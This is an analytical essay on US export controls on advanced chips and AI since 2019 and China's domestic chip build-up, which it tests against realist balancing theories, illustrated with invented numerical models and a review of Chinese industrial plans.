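# China's internal balancing against US chip and AI controls: a test of realist predictions

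## The US controls on chips and AI, 2019 to 2026

In international relations, internal balancing means responding to a stronger or threatening rival by building up one's own economic, technological or military strength, while external balancing means forming or joining alliances. Since 2019, and on a far larger scale since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips, the machines that make them and the computing power that trains artificial intelligence. It has mainly used export controls, which are rules that ban the sale of listed goods, software and know-how abroad or require a license for it. Realists, who explain world politics by the competition of states for power and security, expect a great power under such pressure to balance internally. China has spent heavily on its own chip industry, but it started before the US restrictions. According to the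 Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a 2014 national policy already aimed to build a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030.

### Making an AI chip

Nvidia, the largest American seller of AI accelerators (chips built for the calculations that train and run AI models), owns no chip factory. Its engineers depend on electronic design automation software to lay out chips with tens of billions of transistors, too many to arrange by hand. Three suppliers dominate the market for this software: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, a German-owned firm based in the United States. The finished design goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. TSMC in Taiwan usually makes the most advanced designs.

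The foundry builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film. This cycle repeats dozens of times. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan sell much of the equipment for depositing, etching and inspecting, and foundries making the most advanced chips have few other suppliers.

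Lithography is the hardest step to replace. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which is too long to draw the finest features in one exposure. A foundry can get around this with multi-patterning, which exposes the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns, but every extra exposure takes time and ruins more chips. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and can draw many of the same features in one exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has not let it ship one to China.

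The chip industry calls each generation of manufacturing a process node and labels it in nanometres, such as 7 or 5. A smaller number means a more advanced process, but it no longer measures any particular part of the chip. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 using only DUV machines, so a Chinese foundry with enough DUV equipment can do the same. But it struggles to make much more advanced chips, or to make 7-nanometre chips cheaply and in quantity.

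An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips wired together vertically. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. In the last step, advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a base with very dense wiring. TSMC leads in this step too. Packaging also matters for China because a firm can use it to join several chips made on older nodes into one unit and recover some of the performance of a newer node.

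American companies control some of these steps, and Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean companies control others. To deny China the finished product, Washington had to find a way to regulate what foreign companies sold.

### Huawei and SMIC

The first Trump administration targeted individual companies. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, on its Entity List. The list names foreign organisations that US officials believe act, or might act, against American national security or foreign policy. Anyone sending them goods or technology under US jurisdiction needs a licence from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which often refuses. Huawei lost its unrestricted access to American chips, software and design tools.

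Huawei could still get chips after the listing. Its design arm, HiSilicon, designed processors that TSMC made in Taiwan, and the listing mostly did not cover these foreign-made products. BIS responded in May 2020 by widening the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Any firm anywhere now needed a licence to make chips for Huawei if it used American technology, software or equipment. This affected practically every advanced foundry, because they run American machines. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

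SMIC, China's largest foundry, joined the list in December 2020. For SMIC, BIS presumed refusal only for items needed specifically to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, and it left older generations much more open. Neither listing was a complete ban. The Congressional Research Service cites figures showing that BIS licensed more than $100 billion of exports to the two companies between November 2020 and April 2021. Not every licensed sale necessarily took place, so actual trade may have been considerably smaller. Even so, the figure is evidence against dating China's exclusion from foreign chip technology to 2019.

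### From named firms to a whole country

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration shifted its controls from individual companies to China as a whole. BIS required a licence to sell anyone in China a chip above certain limits on calculating speed and on the speed of its links to other chips, limits that Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded. It restricted components for Chinese supercomputers. It also cut off equipment for factories in China that made logic chips at roughly 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips past comparable thresholds, and barred American citizens and companies from helping such factories without a licence. BIS also applied the foreign direct product rule to the new chip controls, so they covered foreign-made accelerators.

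Nvidia responded within weeks. It slowed the links on its two chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, just under the limit, but largely kept their calculating speed. It sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a well-known language model on the H800. For about a year, the ban on advanced accelerators therefore let through chips that were nearly as good for many purposes.

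BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test and relied on total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed (in trillions of operations a second) by the bit length of the numbers it handles. It added a measure of performance per unit of chip area so that sellers could not avoid the controls by dividing a big chip into small ones. Companies with headquarters in China now also needed a licence when they bought through subsidiaries elsewhere. Nvidia again designed a new chip in response, the H20, which had much less computing power but fast memory. Meanwhile, Washington had persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to bring their controls on chipmaking machines closer to the American ones, and the Japanese and Dutch changes took effect during 2023.

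The December 2024 package targeted inputs for making advanced chips. BIS restricted exports to all of China of HBM and of equipment for advanced packaging and for making advanced memory. It applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines but exempted countries whose own controls matched US policy. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese.

China continued to buy American chipmaking equipment under the controls. Direct US exports of this equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $5.1 billion in 2022 and $4.2 billion in 2024, according to trade data reported by the Congressional Research Service. The 2024 figure was still three times the 2014 level, and the data omit anything American firms sold through third countries. Changxin Memory Technologies, the firm leading China's work on HBM, was still not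 on the Entity List in September 2025 and could still buy American tools. BIS also takes months to prepare a rule, and Chinese buyers have used the warning to stockpile chips and machines. A surge in Chinese purchases just before a rule and a slump just after it may therefore be a poor guide to what Chinese factories could do in either period.

### Looser and tighter since 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could import advanced chips freely, most countries could import them up to a cap, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The second Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

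The administration then tightened some controls and loosened others. In the spring of 2025 it added 42 Chinese organisations to the Entity List and required licences for exports of the H20 and design software. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators anywhere could break US law, because it believed Huawei had developed them in violation of the controls. By July it had dropped the software restriction in exchange for Chinese licences for rare-earth magnets, and in August it licensed the H20. In September it listed 23 more organisations and withdrew the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix import US equipment for their factories in China, with effect from the end of the year.

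On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List to firms at least half owned by companies already on it. This would have mattered a great deal, because Chinese groups had long worked around the list by trading through unlisted subsidiaries. But BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, about six weeks after issuing it, during a trade truce with Beijing. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. In January 2026 BIS also replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, as the law firm Morgan Lewis describes in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

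### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Through all these changes, a Chinese company could lawfully rent the use of chips that it could not lawfully buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore install Nvidia's best accelerators and rent them by the hour to a customer in Beijing.

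On 16 November 2026, BIS filed an interim final rule that restricts remote access to advanced chips. It took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that operators must add together data centres that work as a linked whole. An H100 scores a little under 16,000 on this measure, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which is enough for many commercial uses but far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

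Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case. It exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat. How much computing power China loses will depend on the licences BIS grants.

The second part of the rule covers smuggling and resale. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. American-owned companies in the five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS also made it harder for foundries and packaging firms to treat a chip as uncontrolled when its designer comes from a restricted country. Huawei had earlier used other design firms as fronts to have Ascend chips made at TSMC.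 The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

### What Washington and Beijing call it

US officials have given more than one reason for the controls. The most constant is military. In the text of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the stated danger is that China and other embargoed countries will train models capable of supporting "military- and intelligence-related activities", with weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage among the examples. (The document writes "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence throughout, as a recent executive order requires.)

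Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave a broader reason in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the October rules. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, used similar terms in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), welcoming the 2026 rule as a protection for "America's lead in the AI race".

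Controls can meet one of these aims and fail another. If they are meant to keep particular chips out of weapons laboratories, they could succeed even while China's commercial chip industry flourished. If they are meant to preserve the size of the US lead, a flourishing Chinese industry counts against them. The Congressional Research Service lists a further purpose, slowing China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry, and controls that hastened self-sufficiency would be counterproductive by that standard.

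Beijing does not accept the distinction between security and suppression. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "containment, encirclement and suppression". US officials mostly reject the word containment, and Sullivan said the following month that the controls were narrow measures, not a "technology blockade". On 17 November 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later, on the day the rule took effect, Xi and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal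 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unchanged.

Analysts disagree about whether the controls slowed China or sped up a rival industry. Supporters point to the machines and memory that Chinese firms cannot get. Critics reply that the controls gave those firms a home market that foreign competitors used to dominate, and gave the Chinese state a reason to pay for whatever the market would not. Both could be right, because the controls might increase China's effort and even its domestic chip production while reducing the total computing power it can use, which includes chips it imported, smuggled or rented. China wanted self-reliance before 2019, so growth in its chip industry after that date does not show that the controls caused it, and nobody can observe how the industry would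 have developed without them.

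## What realist theories predict, and what would count against them

China set out to build its own chip industry five years before the Huawei listing, which is hard to explain if the controls caused the build-up. Realism can explain the early start more easily, because realists disagree about what makes a state balance. Some think a state builds up its strength because another state is stronger, however the stronger one behaves. Others think it responds to threats, so a powerful state that acts aggressively meets more resistance than an equally powerful one that does not. Only the threat-based view predicts that export controls should add to China's effort.

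### Waltz and balancing against power

Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist whose work most later realists either extend or attack, started from the premise that no authority exists above states. No state can count on anyone else to protect it, and any state able to hurt it might one day do so. Each must therefore look after itself, which Waltz called self-help. States that fall behind are in danger, so they watch the most successful states and copy what works. Waltz concluded that successful practices spread, and that when one state becomes too strong, others eventually restore a balance.

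Waltz (2000), in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, applied this reasoning to a world in which the United States had no equal. He gave two reasons to think its dominance would be short-lived: dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and weaker states worry about a dominant power's future behaviour even if it acts with moderation and restraint. If the second reason is right, China would balance against the United States even without provocation. Waltz thought China would become a great power "even without trying very hard" if it stayed united and competent. He wrote this almost nineteen years before the United States added Huawei to the Entity List.

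He wrote of Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, that a state with most but not all of the capabilities of a great power is vulnerable to states that have the instruments it lacks. This remark fits the chip case even better. In 2014 China had a huge economy, a large army and nuclear missiles, but it could not make a leading processor.

Waltz also argued that all states except small and poorly endowed ones try to depend less on others, either by producing more at home or by gaining control of the resources they need. Davide Fiammenghi lists this among Waltz's lesser-known hypotheses in an exchange of letters, Fiammenghi, Rosato and colleagues' *Neoclassical Realism and Its Critics* (2018). In Waltz's theory, states also care more about their gains relative to others than about their total gains. Together, these hypotheses imply that China would want its own chip industry even if imported chips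 were better, cheaper and freely available.

Waltz admitted that his theory cannot predict when a balance will return. It describes the pressures on states, but explaining how they respond requires a theory of foreign policy. He also said that balancing is not inevitable, since a dominant power can suppress it, as he thought the United States had done in Europe. This makes the theory hard to refute, because even if China fails to catch up, it may just need more time. Nexon, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, thinks that at best a "weak" variant of balance-of-power theory can survive. Testing the theory on China requires dates and thresholds that Waltz did not supply.

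### Why great powers arm and imitate but rarely ally

Waltz's immediate successors wrote mostly about alliances. Parent and Rosato (2015) argue in *Balancing in Neorealism* that these writers misread the logic of neorealism, as Waltz's theory is usually called. A state that cannot trust others to protect it has little reason to trust an ally, so great powers should arm and imitate constantly but form alliances rarely and with suspicion.

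Joseph Parent and Sebastian Rosato define internal balancing as arming in response to the arming of others and copying competitors' successful military practices. In the 2018 exchange of letters, they report that great powers promptly answered their rivals' build-ups and innovations about 80% of the time between 1816 and 1990. Over the same period, they find only six clear cases of external balancing, five of them during wars. They conclude that one could ignore domestic politics and still explain most of the record.

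This is the best statistical support for expecting China to balance internally, but it concerns armed forces. Scholars who apply the idea to China have also tended to focus on armed forces. For example, Layla Dawood examines China's growing navy in Orsi, Avgustin and Nurnus's *Realism in Practice* (2018). Extending the argument to chips requires treating them as a source of military strength, which seems reasonable because US officials justify the controls on that ground.

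A harder problem is that the great powers Parent and Rosato describe were reacting to a rival's weapons and innovations, not to its refusal to sell them something. Their theory is therefore power-based, and it suggests another explanation for anything China did in 2023. The October 2022 controls came less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If great powers promptly copy important innovations, Chinese AI spending should have jumped after that release even without the controls. So a jump in 2023 is, on its own, poor evidence that the controls had an effect.

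### Walt and balancing against threats

Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, argues that states balance against the most threatening state, which may not be the most powerful. As evidence, he cites 1950, when the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%, but the United States had the larger alliance. If states simply opposed the strongest, much of the world should have aligned against the United States. Similarly, in the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of world industrial production, and Germany and Austria-Hungary only 19.2%, but the United States then joined the stronger side. Walt's explanation is that Germany's aggression made it more dangerous than its strength alone would suggest.

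In *The Origins of Alliance* (1987), Walt breaks threat down into power, geographic proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. The distance between the United States and China did not change between 2018 and 2023, and overall US power changed fairly little. If the controls made the United States more threatening, they probably did so mostly by changing Chinese leaders' beliefs about its intentions. They may also have revealed an offensive capability, which was Washington's ability to cut off a whole industry and get the Dutch and Japanese to help. Such beliefs can change fast. Walt notes that the slow response to Nazi Germany ended once events had removed any doubt about Hitler's aims.

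Walt's theory explains how states choose allies, and his 1988 article tests it on Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. Applying it to a domestic build-up is an inference, but a natural one, because a government frightened enough to look for allies has the same reason to spend more at home. Much of the American argument about restraint rests on this inference. Defense Priorities (2024), a think tank that favours a less ambitious US foreign policy, describes "restrainers" as believing that pursuing global hegemony provokes other powers into counterbalancing. This is a reason to drop the controls only if American conduct affects what Beijing does. If Waltz is right, a more restrained United States would avoid some trouble but still face much the same Chinese chip programme.

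### Taliaferro and the power to extract resources

Neither Waltz nor Walt explains why states under similar pressure respond so differently. Taliaferro (2012), in *Neoclassical realism and resource extraction*, compares China and Japan in the nineteenth century, when both faced Western imperialism. The Qing dynasty could not mobilise the resources to defend China. After the Opium Wars, provincial leaders tried to reform the army and create an arms industry, but this was not enough to halt China's relative decline. In Japan, a group of samurai overthrew the shogunate in 1867–68, and the new leaders spent twenty years methodically copying the military, political and technological practices of the European powers.

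Jeffrey Taliaferro attributes such differences to state power, by which he means a government's relative ability to extract and mobilise resources from its own society. That ability depends on institutions, nationalism and ideology. *State building for future wars* (Taliaferro 2006) argues that external vulnerability gives a state reason to emulate the leading states or to counter them with its own innovations, and that its state power shapes which kind of internal balancing it pursues. This approach, neoclassical realism, adds domestic politics to the external pressures in Waltz's theory.

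The Chinese government can pursue both routes because it has state banks, state investment funds and a party that can direct officials and companies. Building a Chinese EUV machine would be emulation. Compensating for the lack of one by joining many older chips through advanced packaging is closer to innovation. Both are expensive, and a government with less control over its country's savings might not have been able to sustain either.

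Rosato and Parent doubt that this adds much. They say domestic variables can explain only the few cases in which great powers failed to respond. Taliaferro, Steven Lobell and Norrin Ripsman argue in the same exchange that leaders put their state's survival first, but may sacrifice some security to strengthen their position at home if they think the damage will be small. The disagreement has little bearing on whether China would respond at all, but more on how well its government would spend the money.

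### What a build-up before 2019 implies

China's 2014 plan to build a world-leading chip industry is unsurprising under Waltz's power-based theory, because China was growing, the United States was stronger, and China depended on it for an important technology. Under Walt's threat-based theory, a threat should have come before the plan. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American electronic surveillance are one candidate, but if a threat of that kind prompted the plan, the chip controls did not start the build-up. The early date therefore favours Waltz's theory and weakens the claim that containment caused China's drive for self-reliance.

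The controls may still have sped up a programme that was already growing, and a change in its growth rate would be evidence of this. Suppose Chinese state spending on chips had been rising by 15% a year before October 2022. If it continued to rise by 15% afterwards, the controls would appear to have had little effect on China's effort. If it began to rise by 30%, that would be some evidence for the threat-based version, though one would still have to rule out the release of ChatGPT and other events around that time as causes.

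Chinese leaders' statements about containment are weaker evidence than they seem, because a government that wanted a chip industry anyway could cite a hostile foreign power when asking banks, provinces and companies to pay for it. Walt gives an example from the early Cold War, when the World Bank's French executive director remarked that the Communist danger was doing Europe a great service because it brought American help. Xi Jinping may well believe that the United States is encircling China, but he would have reason to say so even if he did not.

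### Five predictions

The theories lead to five predictions about China. An observation that would refute each is given with it.

1. Effort rises with pressure. State money for chips, and the priority that leaders give them, should climb above their earlier path after May 2019 and again after October 2022. An unbroken trend would refute the threat-based version. It would do no harm to the power-based version, which ties Chinese effort to American strength.

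2. The effort is internal. China should build factories and train engineers at home, and should not depend on allies for the missing technology. A pact under which another country developed lithography machines for China, or a joint programme with Russia as large as China's own, would count against Parent and Rosato. But China could hardly fail this test. Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have the technology it needs, and all of them rely on the United States for their security.

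3. China copies the leader's methods. Chinese companies should design accelerators, write software and run foundries on the pattern of Nvidia and TSMC, and officials should borrow American policy tools, as they have done with export-control law. If China put most of its money into some quite different way of computing, that would refute simple imitation. Taliaferro's theory could still accommodate it as innovation. Any latecomer to an industry copies the leader, however, so even a clear success here would not do much to separate realism from its rivals.

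4. Effort persists when pressure eases, or it slackens. On this point the power-based and threat-based versions contradict each other. Suppose the United States offers to sell chips again. If Waltz is right, China keeps building, and a retreat to imports would refute the power-based version. If Walt's theory applies, the effort should slacken, and an undiminished effort would count against it.

5. Effort produces offsetting capacity. Parent and Rosato find that great powers have routinely achieved an effective balance in military capabilities with their competitors. China's effort should likewise replace, in time, what the controls took away. Years of heavy spending that left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have had would refute this, provided that someone sets a deadline. The 2014 plan's own target, 2030, is a reasonable choice.

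The fourth prediction is the most useful, but a sharp fall in China's effort would be much stronger evidence than continued effort. In 2025 Washington licensed Nvidia's H20 and a month later expanded the Entity List. A government that saw both decisions would have no strong reason to think that American intentions had changed, and it might take the chips while continuing to prepare for the next ban. Half-built factories and five-year plans also sustain spending for a while after the original reason for it has gone. Continued effort is compatible with both versions, at least for a few years. A sharp fall would be evidence against Waltz's theory, which gives no reason to expect one while the United States remains ahead.

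The fifth prediction contains two standards, one comparing China with the United States and the other comparing it with a China that never faced the controls. China could recover everything it lost through the controls and still be far behind the United States, because it was behind to begin with. It could also narrow the gap while having less than it would have had without the controls, for instance if American progress slowed. Realists are usually interested in the gap with the United States, but whether the controls backfired depends on the second comparison.

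### Why effort may not become capacity

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue that the "advantage of backwardness" has largely disappeared for advanced weapons. Much writing on rising powers assumes that latecomers have this advantage, which is the time and money they save by using research that the leader has already paid for. Military technology has become exponentially more complex since the second industrial revolution, when the steel, electrical and chemical industries grew in the late nineteenth century. This has changed how states produce weapons and made it harder to match the performance of the best ones. They think this effect is strong enough to cancel out the help that imitators get from globalisation and better communications.

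Gilli and Gilli say that imperial Germany, in the naval race of 1890 to 1915, built a big-gun battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, while China was still struggling to bring its fighters up to American standards. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), they explain why espionage and reverse engineering achieve less than they once did. An imitator needs its own advanced industrial base, and much of the necessary know-how is tacit, meaning that engineers acquire it through practice and cannot fully write it down.

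Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue more broadly that a large economy no longer turns quickly into first-rank military power, because modern weapons take so long to develop and require such broad scientific and engineering skill. If so, China could match the United States in economic output and still remain well behind it in military technology. Waltz cites an early version of this view, Wohlforth's 1999 argument that a balance of power would return, but only after a long time.

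Chipmaking seems to support the Gillis' argument that advanced technology is hard to copy. A lithography machine is at least as hard to copy as a jet fighter, and a Chinese engineer could not learn from stolen drawings how to keep one running at a profitable yield. But chips differ from fighters in ways that help the imitator. Foundries make them by the million, which gives engineers far more practice and can bring in revenue to pay for the next attempt. Buyers can also partly make up for worse chips by using more of them, which may not work with fighters. Three mediocre accelerators can do much of the work of one good one, though they need more electricity and wiring.

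The Gillis' theory also implies that the controls have two opposing effects on Chinese learning, but it does not settle which is larger. If engineers learn mostly by doing, then Chinese engineers who ran American and Dutch machines, with the makers' technicians on hand, were getting some of the best training available, and the controls take that training away. But the controls can also give Chinese toolmakers the customers they need to get practice, because a foundry that can buy excellent foreign tools has little reason to put up with bad Chinese ones.

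### Explanations that do not need balancing

China might have built up its chip industry for reasons that have little to do with a rival's power or threats.

One alternative explanation is an older development plan. Chinese officials long described their route to home-grown technology as introducing foreign technology, digesting it, assimilating it and then innovating again. Countries catching up economically have often subsidised industries they considered important, whether or not they faced an enemy. If this explains the chip programme, spending should follow the planning calendar more closely than the dates of US rules, and China should have pushed about as hard in industries that the US did not restrict.

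Another explanation is domestic institutions, which the legal scholars Anu Bradford, Eileen Li and Matthew Waxman argue shape how the United States and China conduct their technology contest. In China, local governments compete for factories and the party can steer bank lending, so subsidies are a convenient answer to many problems. If this explains the spending, many projects should be duplicated, and money should go to places with political influence as well as to the production steps where China is weakest. Taliaferro could accept most of this, but for him institutions govern the response to outside pressure, while in this explanation they could generate the spending without that pressure.

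Governments may also learn from shocks. A sudden loss of supply reveals a dependence they had ignored, even if no enemy caused it. The worldwide chip shortage that began in 2020 resulted mostly from the pandemic, and afterward the United States, the European Union and Japan all put public money into chip factories, although nobody was trying to contain them. This makes it harder to treat every Chinese subsidy after 2022 as an answer to American pressure. If learning is the main cause, the response should come soon after each shock and focus on whatever was in short supply. Chinese newspapers are one place to look for this pattern.

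The last is market demand. When Nvidia cannot sell its best chips in China, a Chinese cloud company that needs accelerators has to consider Huawei's. Huawei then earns more, invests more and improves its product, even if Chinese officials do nothing. An export ban therefore protects Chinese chipmakers rather like a tariff, except that the exporting country imposes it. The AI boom would have raised demand for chips even without controls, so some of Huawei's growth would have happened anyway, but more of the demand would have gone to Nvidia.

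Whether the controls caused more Chinese chipmaking is a separate question from whether the Chinese state was balancing. If the increase came mostly from market demand, the controls sped up the growth of a rival industry, but this gives realism little support. If Waltz is right, China was balancing all along and the controls changed little. Of these three explanations, only Walt's theory, extended to domestic effort, predicts both that the state was balancing and that the controls increased chipmaking.

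### Measuring the net effect

Suppose the controls did lead to more home production. China also lost foreign chips, and one has to subtract them. The net effect of the controls at a given date is:

net effect = induced home production − foreign supply lost

Induced home production is what Chinese factories make under the controls minus what they would have made without them. Foreign supply lost is what China would have obtained from abroad without the controls minus what it still obtains, including smuggled chips and rented computing power. Subtracting the second from the first gives the change in China's total capacity caused by the controls. The units must measure useful computing power, because a count of chips would treat weak and strong chips as equal.

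US controls can lower Chinese chip production as well as raise it. Controls on finished accelerators send customers to Chinese makers, but controls on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory limit what those makers can produce. The net effect depends on which of these is larger, and it could differ from one type of chip to another.

An example with invented numbers shows how home production can rise while total capacity falls. Without controls, China would have 40 units of home-made computing power and 160 units from abroad, 200 in all. With controls, it has 80 home-made units and 60 from abroad, 140 in all. Induced home production is 40 units and foreign supply lost is 100, so the net effect is −60. Chinese factories make twice as much as they would have without controls, so reports of a production boom would be true even though China has 30% less computing power in total.

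Such a loss may be temporary. In a second example with invented numbers, China's total capacity without controls starts at 100 units and grows by 40% a year. With controls, it starts at 50 units because foreign supply drops at once, but then grows by 60% a year.

| Years after the controls | Total without controls | Total with controls | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| 1 | 140 | 80 | −60 |
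| 2 | 196 | 128 | −68 |
| 3 | 274 | 205 | −70 |
| 4 | 384 | 328 | −56 |
| 5 | 538 | 524 | −14 |
| 6 | 753 | 839 | +86 |

The controlled path overtakes the other after about 5.2 years, which is the logarithm of the initial ratio (100/50) divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the growth factors (1.6/1.4). Capacity grows faster under the controls every year, yet the shortfall in units widens for more than two and a half years, because at the start 40% of 100 is more than 60% of 50. An analyst would therefore conclude from the start that the controls had backfired if they looked only at growth rates, but that the controls had succeeded if they looked only at the totals in year 3.

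On the controlled path, China's total computing since the controls began catches up with the uncontrolled path only after about 7.3 years, because it takes time after overtaking in capacity to make up for the earlier shortfall. That delay could matter a lot to a government that thinks the next few years of AI development will be decisive, even if China ends up with more capacity later.

The crossing date depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. If capacity under the controls grows by 50% a year instead of 60%, it takes about 10 years to overtake what capacity would have been without them. At 45% it takes almost 20 years, and at 40% it never does. The date also depends on the size of the initial loss. If the controls had removed only 30 of the 100 units, growth of 60% would close the gap in about 2.7 years. The growth rate without controls is the hardest of these numbers to estimate.

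## Plans, speeches and state money before and after the controls

China's government has published targets for reducing its dependence on foreign technology since 2006, twelve years before Washington first cut a large Chinese technology company off from American chips and sixteen years before the October 2022 controls. This long earlier record makes it possible to check whether the pace of China's efforts changed after the restrictions began.

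### The plans before 2018

In February 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a 15-year science and technology programme. Its targets for 2020 were to raise research and development (R&D) spending above 2.5% of GDP and cut reliance on foreign technology to 30% or less, according to Xinhua's *China maps out plan for science development* (2006). The US National Academies list sixteen engineering "megaprojects" under the programme, two of them on chips. One covered high-end general-purpose chips, electronic components and basic software, and the other the manufacture of very large integrated circuits. Cao, Suttmeier and Simon (2006), in *China's 15-year science and technology plan*, highlighted its commitment to "indigenous innovation" and thought the government still had to balance home-grown effort against engagement with foreign science.

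No new US restriction on chips came shortly before this programme. A defender of the threat-based theory could point to older threats. Nicholas Borst, in *The Economic Costs of China's Self-Reliance Drive*, traces the Communist Party's wish for self-reliance to the Korean War embargo, the Soviet withdrawal of aid and advisers in the 1960s, and the sanctions after Tiananmen in 1989. These memories probably mattered. But with a list this long, some threat precedes every Chinese plan, so finding one is weak evidence for the theory.

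The State Council issued chip policies in 2001 and 2011 (standards office SESEC, 2020). Its much more ambitious guidelines of June 2014 created a leading group of senior officials and a national investment fund (China Daily, 2014). The justification also changed. In 2011 and 2012, officials had presented chips mainly as a foundation for growth and competitiveness, according to *Chips for China I* (2022), from Stanford University's DigiChina project. In September 2013, the *People's Daily* reported that Vice-Premier Ma Kai had tied chips to "national information security", and the 2014 guidelines made the same link.

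Ma spoke three months after the first Snowden disclosures. DigiChina connects the change in language to Xi Jinping's broader redefinition of national security, which he announced in April 2014. China also had an economic motive, since it was spending more on imported chips than on imported crude oil. The new language fits all three explanations, none of which involves a US chip ban.

China issued its industrial plan Made in China 2025 in May 2015, three months after the US Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List, which stopped Intel from supplying them with processors. But officials had begun drafting the plan well before the listing. A technical roadmap followed in September, and an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that it already included processors, memory and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.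 This was about four years before the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping an EUV machine to China. Beijing had therefore identified much of what it would later be denied. Its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, issued in July 2017, also came before any broad US restriction on AI chips.

### The ZTE ban and the later plans

In April 2018 Washington barred ZTE, a partly state-owned telecoms company, from buying American chips because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran. The company could not build its products without the chips and was soon close to bankruptcy. President Trump rescued it at Xi's request.

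*China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this episode, not October 2022, was decisive for Chinese chip policy. In July 2018 a science ministry newspaper ran a series on 35 technologies in which foreigners could choke off supply, seven of them in chips. In November Xi said that rising unilateralism was "forcing us to travel the road of self-reliance", and state media deleted "self-reliance" from their international editions. The deletion makes the remark better evidence than most speeches, because Xi could hardly have meant the phrase to impress Washington if his own media were hiding it from foreign readers.

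In mid-2020, about eleven weeks after the United States widened the foreign direct product rule against Huawei, the State Council issued Document No. 8. It exempted most Chinese chip companies from most import duties and profits taxes, some for up to ten years. It also allowed for imports of chipmaking equipment but treated them as temporary. CSIS finds that state support had by then shifted from the most profitable opportunities to the gaps in China's supply chain.

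The 14th Five-Year Plan followed in March 2021. The premier, Li Keqiang, named high-end chips, processors and operating systems as areas for breakthroughs and promised that R&D spending would rise by more than 7% a year, Taipei Times (2021) reported. R&D spending had grown by more than 10% a year over the previous five years, so the target did not require faster growth. According to the same report, the pandemic chip shortage had added to the urgency.

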